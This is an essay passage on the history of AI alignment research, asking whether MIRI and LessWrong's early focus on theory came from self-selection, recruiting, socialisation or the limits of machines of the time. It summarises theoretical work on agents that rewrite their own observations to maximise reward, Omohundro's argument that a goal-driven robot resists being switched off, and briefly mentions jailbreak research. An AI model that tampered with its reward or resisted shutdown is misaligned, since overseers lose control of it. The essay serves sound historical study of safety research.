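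Another commenter, who had worked with DARPA, asked Yudkowsky for published mathematics or working code and got neither. The commenter concluded that other people had a better chance of building safe AI and announced a plan to read their work instead. The exchange was rude, so it is hard to say whether the lack of code or the personalities did more to end it. Even so, people who judge research by working programs would have had little reason to stay.

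A programmer who asked Muehlhauser for advice got a friendlier answer, but no obvious route into research. Muehlhauser wrote that the institute needed lots of help "besides elite young math/compsci talent" and suggested contacting a colleague. Some readers took this as a polite dismissal, but he denied it. The programmer's question shows that LessWrong attracted programmers who wanted to help, some of whom could have run experiments if MIRI had asked.

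Surveys of LessWrong readers and effective altruists can measure how many were programmers, but they cannot show how some became researchers and others did not. Almost none of these people ever did alignment research, and the few who did may have been unlike the rest.

### Self-selection or the employer's choice?

Suppose that nine of an institute's ten researchers prefer theory. They might have got there in either of two ways (the figures are invented):

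- 90 theorists and 10 experimentalists apply, and the institute hires one in ten of each.
- 30 theorists and 70 experimentalists apply, and the institute hires nine of the theorists and one of the experimentalists.

In both cases, the number of theorists per experimentalist on the staff is

(theorists ÷ experimentalists among applicants) × (theorists' chance of being hired ÷ experimentalists' chance of being hired)

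In the first case this is 9 × 1 = 9. In the second it is 3/7 × 21 = 9, because the institute hires 30% of the theorists who apply but only 1 in 70 of the experimentalists. The staff lists are the same, but the first institute got its theorists entirely through self-selection, while the second heavily favoured them in hiring. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who applied. Learning whether LessWrong itself attracted theorists also requires knowing how many readers of each kind considered applying but didn't.

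The evidence about MIRI suggests that self-selection and MIRI's recruiting both favoured theory. LessWrong's readers included programmers as well as theorists. Those who enjoyed MIRI's problems had a reason to keep working on them unpaid, while those who preferred to build things could see from the reading list that they would do little of it. MIRI then looked for mathematical talent among the people who remained. We can't tell from this evidence how large either effect was.

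In 2012 Muehlhauser explained that MIRI was recruiting in mathematics and computer science because much of the work would require new mathematics. This was before MIRI made mathematical research its main activity and before it hired any of the six researchers who joined in 2014 and 2015, so their tastes cannot explain why it thought the problem was mathematical. Their tastes may explain why it kept that approach, because people who have passed a long trial on decision theory are unlikely to favor a different one.

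Even so, the people MIRI hired for a mathematical programme were evidently able to widen it. By October 2016, only about a year after joining, Taylor was leading MIRI's second agenda, which was on machine learning, although it was still theoretical in style. MIRI described the new agenda as a natural result of hiring researchers with their own perspectives rather than a change of strategy. Its next two recruits were going to work on agent foundations, but it hoped the couple after them would work on machine learning.

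MIRI came closest to naming taste as a requirement after the early period had ended, when it was looking for engineers. Its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) warned readers who were not excited by logical inductors or MIRI's work on decision theory that they probably would not be excited by the new research either. MIRI wanted people who would like to see the same confusions attacked with software and experiments "in a manner that yields theoretical satisfaction", so it was not enough for an engineer to like making programs work.

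## Researchers outside the rationalist community in the same years

MIRI's recruitment process favoured people who liked theory. Other researchers came to think seriously about advanced AI without going through that process, usually after training in computer science. If the tastes of MIRI's recruits explain why the early field was theoretical, these outsiders should have run more experiments in the same years.

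Until about 2015, the best-known alignment researchers outside the rationalist community mostly worked with definitions, equations and thought experiments. They studied artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can solve a wide variety of problems.

### Universal agents and a stubborn chess robot

Marcus Hutter was working at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA when he devised AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser on which Soares based his box example. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but conceded that it was more a formal definition than an algorithm.

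Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg then used the same ideas to define intelligence itself, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They scored an agent π by adding up how well it does in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

intelligence of π = Σ 2^−*K*(μ) × *V*(π, μ)

*V* is the agent's expected reward in that environment, from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. If one agent does perfectly in a 10-bit world, another does perfectly in a 12-bit world, and each earns nothing anywhere else, the first scores four times as high. Some critics reject this extra weight on simple worlds, for example in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Jan Leike and Hutter found another weakness in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). An agent can score well just by memorising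 what AIXI would do over a long enough initial period, because later rewards count for so little.

Hutter and Legg were more interested in understanding intelligence than in making it safe, although Hutter's 2005 book discussed agents that tamper with their own reward. Steve Omohundro, who had done machine-learning research, was worried about safety. He presented "The Basic AI Drives" at the first AGI conference in 2008. In the text of his talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he argued that even a chess robot could be harmful. A robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

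The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. According to Burden et al., Omohundro also expected machines to improve themselves, behave rationally, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources. He had no experiments to support this and thought the logic was easy enough for his nine-year-old nephew to understand. But in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled audience members standing up, red in the face, and screaming at him. A working program that disabled its own off switch might have been more persuasive, and Leike's team built one on a small grid in 2017.

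### Why an agent would alter its own inputs

The most detailed result came in 2011 from Mark Ring of IDSIA and Laurent Orseau of a French agricultural research institute. Their paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describes a hypothetical agent like AIXI that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world to represent anything that lets the agent rewrite what it observes. The box starts by passing everything through unchanged. At each step the agent chooses an action and writes a program for the box, and that program can set the agent's reward reading to 1.

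The agent does not know at first whether there is a box. Let *p* be the probability it gives to there being one, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Then:

- If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and at worst 0 when it doesn't, so it expects at least *p*.
- If it leaves the box alone, it gets *r* when the box exists and at best 1 when it doesn't, so it expects at most *pr* + (1 − *p*).

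The agent will therefore use the box as soon as *p* is greater than *pr* + (1 − *p*), which simplifies to

*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists. An agent that expects 0.9 has to be 91% sure. These thresholds are cautious, because they assume the worst about using the box and the best about ignoring it. An agent that explores can become almost certain that the box exists, so it will end up using it unless honest work already earns the maximum reward. The agent is working as designed, since its only goal is to receive high rewards.

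Ring and Orseau examined three other agents. A goal-seeking agent will use the box to make its goal appear to have been reached, if that goal is defined by its observations. A prediction-seeking agent will use the box to give itself observations that are easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone most of the time, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up.

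Ring and Orseau then let the world read and change the agent's code. An agent with a delusion box can get the maximum reward forever, as long as nobody alters its code. Under some simplifying assumptions, it therefore acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. Omohundro had reached a similar conclusion by reasoning about a chess robot.

Ring and Orseau called their steps "statements" and "arguments" because not all of them were complete proofs, but they did not run any programs. They knew that rewards go wrong in practice, and mentioned that a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will learn to turn in circles. They studied agents that no computer could run because only such agents are sure to find the best strategy, which helps to show the most that real agents could achieve. Soares gave much the same reason for studying solutions in principle. Ring and Orseau's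 paper and its companion, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), won that year's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize, so the rationalist community was not the only one that rewarded theory.

Bill Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, suggested in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent could be kept from deluding itself by defining its goal in terms of its model of the world instead of what it observes. He used his dogs as an example. He cared about their happiness and judged that they were content in the kitchen, even though he could neither see nor hear them. Deluding himself would have made it harder to look after them.

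In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent observes a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then resets at random. The agent can also replace what it observes with a value it chooses. It earns a point whenever its action matches the variable's next real value. If it keeps observing the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, averaging (3 + ½) / 4 = 0.875. If it replaces its observations, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it keeps observing the variable. Hibbard admitted that examples do not prove the idea works in general. The designer also has to describe the goal in a way that matches something in the model the agent learns, a difficulty Soares later illustrated with the example of diamond.

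Hibbard used a computer only to check a mathematical claim, by searching 1,458 small models. He wrote that even approximations to AIXI needed too much computing power to be used in real-world agents. This is clear evidence from outside MIRI for the era explanation, though it applies to AIXI-like agents and not to simpler learning programs.

All six researchers studied these questions mainly through theory, so the field could have been theoretical even without the rationalist community. But these six are the people later alignment researchers cite, and those later researchers were mostly theorists looking for theory. Choosing outsiders from their references will tend to turn up more theorists.

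AGI researchers had also selected themselves. The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, describes most AI work of the time as "narrow AI" research on tasks such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases, and contrasts it with practical work on AGI. People who left mainstream AI to think about machines nobody could build were probably unusually comfortable with speculation. Some AGI researchers did practical work, though, so theory was not the only option even in this small community.

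### Paperclips and staples at Berkeley

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley is a better test, because its members had worked in mainstream machine learning and robotics. Pieter Abbeel, for instance, had helped teach a helicopter to perform aerobatics. In June 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues) proposed a mathematical definition of the alignment problem.

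Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program only watches a person. A robot that copies the person's goals may try to get coffee for itself. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is also a poor teacher, because they will not stop to show the robot where the spare supplies are. The researchers therefore described alignment as a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is.

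In their main example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes either two of one kind or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that staples are much better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, those items are worth 1.00, or 0.02 less. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

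Choosing staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51. Making one of each is therefore better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45, and by symmetry below 51/92, or about 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that the best demonstration for a robot is not always the one an expert would give when working alone. They also proved that the robot can behave optimally using only the current situation and its beliefs about what the person wants, which makes the game much easier to solve than most games of its kind.

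They then ran an experiment in which a simulated person steered a simulated robot around a grid. For each of 500 random sets of preferences, they compared an expert's route with one designed to teach, and the robot did better after the teaching route. The experiment illustrated a theory they had already worked out, so the paper as a whole is theory-first.

Abbeel's part in the paper is informative because his training stayed the same while the subject changed. Despite his practical background, he and his colleagues began their work on alignment with definitions and proofs, as the weak era claim predicts. This is only one paper, though, and people often start on a new problem by defining it. Progress towards practical use was slow. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games, including one about choosing recipes, but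 said this was still far from dealing with the real world.

### What applicants proposed in 2015

The Future of Life Institute's grants allow a broader comparison because people from different backgrounds answered the same call at about the same time. Initial proposals were due on 1 March 2015 and full proposals on 17 May. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, reported that 37 of almost 300 proposals were funded.

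The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives abstracts for 34 of the 37 projects. Eleven deal with forecasting, strategy, policy, law, economics, ethics or education, and the other 23 are technical. In the table, a project counts as theoretical if the applicants proposed proofs, formal models or methods with guarantees, and did not mention testing anything on a running program or on data. It counts as experimental if they proposed mainly to build or test programs, and as mixed if they proposed both kinds of work.

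| Technical projects | Theoretical | Mixed | Experimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 with leaders from MIRI, FHI or LessWrong | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 with other leaders | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 7 on machines as intelligent as people, or more so | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 on other systems | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The applicants planned some practical work in 16 of the 23 projects. Half of the rationalist projects were theoretical, compared with about a quarter of the others. The selection explanation predicts a gap in this direction, but the gap depends on how one reads a single abstract.

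The abstract is from MIRI, whose researchers proposed to "build toy models" of powerful AI systems, see how they behaved, and look for formal foundations. One toy model was of an agent that does not resist its programmers when they correct it. The table counts the project as theoretical for two reasons. The researchers compared their toy models to one that the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky wrote down in 1903, long before anyone could launch a multistage rocket. And the papers by MIRI researchers that the Future of Life Institute lists among the results, including *Logical Induction*, are largely mathematical. The proposal could also be read as a mixture of theory and experiment. If the table counted it as mixed, one rationalist project in four would be theoretical and the gap would disappear.

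Two other projects were hard to classify. Both were by academic teams that proposed methods with mathematical guarantees, one for machine learning in unfamiliar conditions and one for reasoning about probabilities. The teams may well have meant to test these methods. Counting both projects as mixed would reduce the number of theoretical projects to five out of 23.

The academics' projects were often much closer to existing technology than MIRI's. One team wanted to find out why image-recognition networks make mistakes when images are changed in ways too small for people to see. Another planned software for testing how easily an attacker could fool a learning system. Futurism's *Elon Musk-Backed Future of Life Institute Gives Out $7 Million* mentions a project led by Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University to make robots explain their decisions to people. Russell's project was in between,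 since his team proposed both a mathematical framework and experiments.

IDSIA's researchers disagreed with MIRI's approach most directly. They also asked how a machine that keeps improving itself could remain benevolent, but they complained that the usual mathematical proofs relied on unrealistic assumptions, "thus not proving much at all". They added that a machine that must prove its successors safe will run into logical obstacles and gradually lose trust in them. They proposed studying machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves, test each change against experience and keep those that work. Both teams wrote about nearly the same problem in the same spring, so the technology of 2015 cannot have forced anyone to choose proofs. Yet the early papers by Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA and his collaborators included "About Understanding" and a call for a theory of tasks, so even this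 project led to some conceptual work.

By 2015, some researchers from the rationalist community were proposing experiments. Kaj Sotala, who had criticised Soares's essay on LessWrong, received the smallest grant, $20,000, to study whether machines could learn concepts the way people do. He planned a literature review and experiments with deep learning. Owain Evans of FHI wanted to infer people's preferences from their often irrational choices and test the results on real data. Christiano, by contrast, proposed a theoretical project on machines that act as a human overseer would have wanted.

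### Did the academics change what they were doing?

Some of the academics may have applied the label "safety research" to work they already intended to do. The Future of Life Institute tried to prevent this by looking for projects that ordinary funders would not support. But it accepted work on near-term problems if the solutions might be first steps towards solving long-term problems, and it asked applicants how the project fitted into their present research.

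Some of the results look like continuations of earlier work. They include papers on hash functions and on privacy in learning algorithms, and a technical report on self-improvement from 2013, two years before the grants began. If these researchers would have run the same experiments anyway, their projects show what computer science departments were doing in 2015 rather than how someone would choose to work after becoming worried about superintelligence.

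The seven projects on machines at least as intelligent as people avoid some of this problem. Three of them were theoretical, compared with four of the other 16. So theory was associated with the subject as well as with the route, and the two overlap because MIRI's project is among the seven. The weak era claim would explain the association with the subject, since such machines did not exist. But two of the seven teams planned experiments. IDSIA's team was one, and the other built a simple model of how the brain chooses its goals, to see whether those goals would drift as the system learned.

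The grant winners are also a poor guide to who applied, because the rejected proposals are confidential. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 so that the programme could fund every proposal the reviewers considered among the strongest, but the reviewers might still have turned down dozens of theorists or experimentalists. The applicants wrote their proposals in 2015, after deep learning had become impressive, so their plans are weak evidence about what outsiders would have done in 2005.

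### How separate were the outsiders?

The two groups had influenced each other, which makes comparing them less useful. According to LessWrong (2020), Yudkowsky argued earlier than Ring and Orseau that AIXI would take control of its reward channel. MIRI published a paper by Carl Shulman on Omohundro's drives in 2010, according to EA Forum's *Basic AI drive*. Hibbard cited Yudkowsky and designed his remedy partly in response to Daniel Dewey, who had written about similar problems while at MIRI.

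Some of MIRI's theory in turn built on work from the academic AGI community. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) used a model similar to Orseau and Ring's to study agents that change themselves only after proving that the change is safe.

By 2016 the groups were meeting regularly. That June, MIRI and FHI held a 22-day series of talks and workshops, with more than 50 people from 25 institutions, including Russell. Steunebrink went to two of the workshops, even though his team had criticised MIRI's methods. Tom Everitt and Daniel Filan of the Australian National University also attended, a month after they and colleagues including Hutter posted a theoretical paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. The paperclip example in the Berkeley paper recalls Bostrom's, and Hadfield-Menell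 and colleagues cite his *Superintelligence* and thank the Future of Life Institute for funding. One of the 2015 grants paid for a workshop for 45 AI students, intended to "spread key reasoning skills and community norms throughout the AI community".

This contact could hide a real difference between the routes. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of rationalists do theory, compared with 80% of outsiders who have met rationalists and 50% of outsiders who haven't. If half the outsiders have met rationalists, 65% of outsiders do theory. The gap between the groups is then 25 points, but it would have been 40 without the contact.

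The earliest outside work was the least influenced by the rationalist community. Hutter developed AIXI at about the time Yudkowsky was founding MIRI, and none of the six works Ring and Orseau cited came from the rationalist community. These early researchers are the best examples of outsiders who came to theory independently, but they were also among the most strongly self-selected AGI researchers. The Berkeley researchers had more ordinary training, but they had read Bostrom by the time they wrote about alignment.

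Hutter, Omohundro, Ring and Orseau did theory-first work on advanced AI without being recruited through the rationalist community, so such recruitment was not necessary for that work. Researchers seem to have turned to theory because of the subject itself, which fits the weak era claim, though by 2015 IDSIA's researchers were planning experiments on the same questions. Recruitment through the rationalist community may have pushed people further towards theory, but four grants are too few to show by how much.

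## What the community taught and rewarded after entry

Nate Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI in 2014, according to MIRI's staff page. By the end of that year he was the lead author of its agenda on agent foundations. He had gone from writing working software to arguing that the most important problems were ones for which nobody could write a program even in principle. He may have left Google because he already wanted to do mathematics, but his interests may also have changed after he arrived at MIRI. The socialisation explanation is that this happened to many others too.

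MIRI hoped to change people. Muehlhauser's plan in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* included a part headed "Attracting and creating superhero mathematicians".

### How newcomers could have learned to prefer theory

Most newcomers started by reading a long course by a single author, Yudkowsky, who approached intelligence through probability and decision theory. He and the economist Robin Hanson had been the main writers of a group blog, Overcoming Bias, since November 2006. When Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009, he used his old posts as its first content, arranged in "sequences" to be read in order. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many of today's prominent researchers credit his essays and fan fiction with helping them decide to join the field. This is good evidence that his writing recruited people, but not that it changed how they liked to work.

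Soares's research guide may have done more to change that, because it recommended both problems to work on and skills to learn. It left out machine learning, so someone who followed it for two years would have become much better at logic than at training networks. People tend to enjoy what they are good at, and by then running experiments would have meant starting again as a beginner.

LessWrong's readers vote on posts, and authors can see the scores. An author can write up an argument in an evening, while an experiment might take two months and produce a single post. An author who wanted readers' approval could therefore get it much faster by writing arguments, even if readers liked experiments just as much.

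Jobs would have had a similar effect. Before 2015, anyone who wanted a salary for work on AI safety usually had to interest MIRI's mathematicians or FHI's philosophers. Universities were not much of an alternative. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". A doctoral student who ran an experiment on the safety of advanced AI in 2012 might have got no credit for it from MIRI and FHI or from other academics.

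Members could also learn to distrust mainstream machine learning. As late as 2018, MIRI thought that even major progress on making existing systems robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice". Anyone who believed this would see most experiments on neural networks as a waste of time. But good arguments might have persuaded them. In that case they learned something about the machines of the time, and the weak era claim explains their choice to work on theory better than pressure from friends does.

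### How decision theory became central

The best evidence from the early years comes from Wei Dai, who worked on decision theory with other LessWrong readers. In 2025 he listed three "founder effects" of Yudkowsky's that he considered harmful. (Biologists use the term for traits that are common in a population only because its few founders happened to have them.) In his view, Yudkowsky had left the field with these beliefs:

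- The main plan should be to race to build a friendly AI before somebody builds an unfriendly one.
- Metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, is a solved problem, which makes decision theory the most important open philosophical problem for AI safety.
- Academic philosophers aren't very good at their jobs, and alignment researchers can solve the necessary philosophical problems themselves.

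Wei Dai had always argued against the first belief and to some extent against the other two, "but perhaps not hard enough because I personally benefitted from them". He was interested in decision theory before he found the community, which told him the subject was centrally important and took his ideas seriously.

He has also described how this came about. Yudkowsky had worked out a new decision theory but held off publishing it so that he could use it to test people's ability to do this kind of research. He dropped hints on LessWrong and asked people at the institute to reproduce the idea. Nobody got very close until Wei Dai posted updateless decision theory, which combined his guess at Yudkowsky's idea with some of his own and other people's. An agent using this theory follows the plan that would have looked best before it knew which situation it would be in, rather than choosing the action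 that looks best in its present situation.

Before he saw the hints, Wei Dai had not connected decision theory with AI safety, although he was interested in both. He had mostly given up on anyone caring about his ideas. He had also accepted what he took to be the academic consensus on Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor prepares two boxes. The open one contains $1,000. The closed one contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The consensus was to take both boxes, because your choice cannot change what is already in them. But if the predictor is right with probability *q*, the average winnings are:

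- closed box only: *q* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000

Taking only the closed box therefore wins more on average whenever *q* is above 0.5005. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends doing so, and Wei Dai later did too.

Wei Dai was already interested in decision theory when he arrived, which supports the selection explanation. Teaching and reward mattered too, because Yudkowsky connected the subject with AI and the recognition gave Wei Dai a reason to continue. The hints might have meant nothing to him without his earlier interest, but he might also have dropped the subject if he had received no hints and had no audience.

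Wei Dai has called it a fluke that decision theory became a central concern of AI safety. He pointed out that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where Yudkowsky has less influence, show little interest in it as a safety problem, nor do academic philosophers show much in the updateless version. Another researcher thought these questions become fairly obvious to anyone who thinks about digital minds and simulations. Dai replied that the people at the institute had been thinking about AI and had seen the hints, but had still gone in other directions.

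That is good evidence that Yudkowsky determined which theory people worked on, but much weaker evidence that they did theory only because of him. Hutter, Ring and Orseau did theoretical work on AIXI without help from LessWrong, so the institute's researchers might still have done theory without Yudkowsky and proved different theorems.

The recruits may also have influenced the agenda. In the 2025 discussion, one commenter criticised the early community for attracting "mathy types rather than engineer types", and had heard that MIRI prioritised decision theory partly because of the researchers it had available. This is hearsay, but if it is true, MIRI taught newcomers to value decision theory partly because earlier recruits were good at it.

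### A study of the community's culture

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues carried out the most detailed study of how the community produces and spreads its ideas. Their paper, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", appeared in an April 2024 special issue on "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power". They examined the community's forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that people interested in existential risk, the far future and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) had merged into one community, and that its recruitment and research reinforce each other.

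*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study by Ahmed and her colleagues as an ethnography. It reports their findings that close networks and shared jargon give the community influence, that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that they risk coming to think alike. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that many members had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy or physics. She said they read a common set of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. They also posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's work.

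All this is to be expected if the community shapes its members, but little of it concerns the period before 2017. *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, *The Precipice* in 2020 and MacAskill's book in 2022, so none of them can have influenced MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013. Ahmed told Overthink that the project began in 2022, and that the team started its look at who worked on AI safety with the FTX Future Fund, a large grant-maker that year. The community has already rewarded grant recipients, so they would probably resemble one another even if nobody had changed after joining.

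Ahmed and her colleagues asked how the community maintains itself, and did not measure members' tastes before and after they joined. A second project may come closer to the question. It concerned the working practices of alignment researchers, according to a talk notice from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Ahmed is also a critic of the field, and in the podcast she described its growing influence on universities and companies as those institutions falling for hype.

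Their paper begins with an imaginary computer science student worried about the ethics of technology. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building large language models and spends evenings reading forum papers about how to make them safer. In this example the reading and the forum lead to work on learning systems, but in 2010 the same habits could have led a student to decision theory. A close community can explain why its members work in similar ways, but whether they do theory or experiments depends on what its leading members value. Socialisation doesn't explain why the early leaders valued theory.

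Other evidence of pressure to conform is also recent. The Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong that opened in 2018, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members. Transformer reports that working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in. According to *What just happened?*, an essay about the field in later years, researchers are often less open to alternatives because they want to stay in "existing networks of power, money, and ideological security".

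### What researchers said about theory in 2023 and 2024

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), Euan McLean of the research organisation FAR.AI interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds whom he could easily track down, and he warns that they may not represent the field.

When he asked about the field's mistakes, nine of them said it relied too much on abstract arguments, especially Yudkowsky's sequences and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Four made a similar complaint about research, mostly past research, and two people pointed to MIRI's use of idealised agents such as AIXI. People who didn't raise a point did not necessarily disagree with it.

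Alex Turner's example of a belief people had picked up from reading was Bostrom's warning against using reinforcement learning to align an AGI. By Turner's account, Bostrom argued that it would train the machine to maximise reward and so to tamper with its own reward signal. Turner thought some machines might turn out this way, but he considered it an empirical question rather than a basic property of reinforcement learning. If he is right, readers of *Superintelligence* accepted as theory a claim they could have begun to test in a small gridworld.

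Four people thought that many in the field did not think enough for themselves. Ole Jorgensen suspected that lots of people were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring", and Turner worried about hero worship. This is the clearest support in the interviews for socialisation. But McLean lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Christiano as the admired figures, and Christiano ran the Atari experiment, so someone who copied him in 2017 would have started training networks.

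Other interviewees favoured different explanations. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI by saying that when it did much of its theoretical work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He said that experiments had looked "way less good three, four years ago", which puts the change at around 2020, not 2017. Holly Elmore accused people in the field of persuading themselves that the best way to save the world was to do work they already found fun. She was explaining their preference for technical work over politics, but people who enjoyed proofs could have talked themselves into choosing theory over experiment in the same way.

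Nobody from MIRI took part, because none of the several staff McLean approached was available. He considered this a particular problem because so many interviewees criticised MIRI. The interviews therefore left out the people best placed to say whether they had changed after joining. They also took place when language models had made experiments easy and popular, which may have made the earlier theoretical work look like more of a mistake than it did at the time.

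### Tests that could single out socialisation

Three comparisons would help to distinguish learned tastes from original ones:

| Comparison | What socialisation predicts | What else could produce this |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers and members of several years' standing | Long-standing members are more theoretical | Experimentalists left early, or later recruits differed |
| People with similar training who joined different groups | Those who joined MIRI do more theory than those who joined a machine-learning laboratory | Each person chose the group that suited them |
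| The same people before and after leaving | They drift back towards experiments | They left because their tastes had already changed, or the machines had improved |

Nobody seems to have tried any of these on early alignment researchers. The closest study is *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*. Vael Gates talked to the researchers about risks from advanced AI, and five to six months later 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Years of reading and discussion could presumably have a much larger effect than one conversation. But the effect was self-reported, there was no comparison group, and the researchers' beliefs about risk may have changed without affecting whether they liked proofs.

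Counts of the field's output cannot replace such tests. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events such as publications, grants and the founding of organisations, shows the share concerned with foundations and strategy falling from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The first figure is about six events out of nine. Even a much fuller list would show only that the field had changed, because it would not follow individual people.

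The comparison between newcomers and long-standing members is the easiest to make, and it faces an obvious objection: people may stay because they already agreed. Suppose 40 people join, and 20 of them prefer theory. Five years later 20 people remain. Of these, 14 preferred theory when they arrived and 16 prefer it now (the figures are invented). The share preferring theory has risen from 50% to 80%, and the rise has two parts:

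- change among those who stayed: 80% − 70% = 10 points
- departures: 70% − 50% = 20 points

Only the first part can be socialisation in the sense of a learned taste. Measuring it requires knowing what kind of work each person preferred on arrival, including those who later left. The community's rewards could still have caused the departures. If experimentalists left because nobody would pay for their work, for example, the community would have become more theoretical without making any member more theoretical.

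Comparing similar people who joined different groups would be more convincing if chance had decided who joined which. MIRI's workshops might provide such a comparison. If MIRI kept a list of people who narrowly missed an invitation, their later work would show what people of similar ability and interests did with less contact with MIRI. There may be only a few dozen of them, and some will have attended a later workshop, which would make them more like the people who were invited.

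LessWrong's archive could supply much of the data for the first comparison, because each post has a date, a score and an author's name or pseudonym. Researchers could collect all the posts by people who wrote about AI there in 2009 or 2010, hide the names and dates, and ask readers to classify each post as conceptual, mathematical or experimental. The best period to study would be from March 2009 to the image-recognition result of 2012, because learning systems changed less in those years than afterwards and MIRI had not yet made mathematics its main work. If the same people's posts became steadily more theoretical in that time, neither better learning systems nor a change in who was posting could explain it.

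Post scores could show whether readers rewarded theory. If authors wrote more theory after a theoretical post scored well, the score may not be the reason, because people who are good at theory would get higher scores and write more of it anyway. The displayed totals also include votes cast years later, so a fair test would need the date of each vote.

An archive of posts has other gaps. Someone who ran experiments at work and discussed philosophy on LessWrong in the evenings would look like a theorist. People who left usually stopped posting, so researchers would have to track them through their publications or jobs. Even a person's first post wouldn't show their original taste if they had already been reading Overcoming Bias for two years. A few dozen people did most of the early research, so it would probably be quicker to ask them for applications, coursework and emails from before they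 first read Yudkowsky.

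## What changed once capable systems existed

The public careers of early alignment researchers show what they did once learning systems became capable. If they did theory only because the machines of their time were too limited for useful experiments, we would expect them to have taken up experiments when the machines improved.

### Theorists who took up experiments

Paul Christiano was active on LessWrong from 2010 and was doing significant alignment research by 2013, according to *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021. Christiano wrote several papers on agent foundations before he turned to the 2017 Atari experiment. How he entered the field and his early training stayed the same, so neither can explain why he moved from theory to experiments.

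A new view of how advanced AI might be built better explains the move to experiments. In 2016 Christiano argued that people might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, which he called "prosaic AGI". Ngo recounts that Christiano was arguing against people who thought nobody could do useful work before knowing more about what powerful AI would look like, and against people who thought nobody could align an AI built this way. If advanced AI might be a larger version of existing neural networks, experiments on those networks are worth running. If the weak era claim is right, someone who came to believe this would switch to experiments.

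Jan Leike entered the field through a doctorate under Marcus Hutter. In 2015 he was proving theorems about AIXI, and in 2017 he worked on both the Atari experiment and the gridworlds. So two theorists who had entered the field by different routes took up experiments at about the same time, which suggests that something in those years prompted the change. But they worked on the Atari paper together, so their cases are not independent. They had also joined OpenAI and DeepMind, where they had computers, engineers and colleagues who ran experiments every day.

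Capable systems gave Jacob Steinhardt new things to study, but he hardly had to change his mind, because he had expected all along to learn from such systems. He defended statistical methods against Yudkowsky in 2013, when he was a student, and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five other researchers in 2016. Much of his doctoral research was mathematical, on how to learn from data that an adversary has partly corrupted. By 2023 he was studying jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

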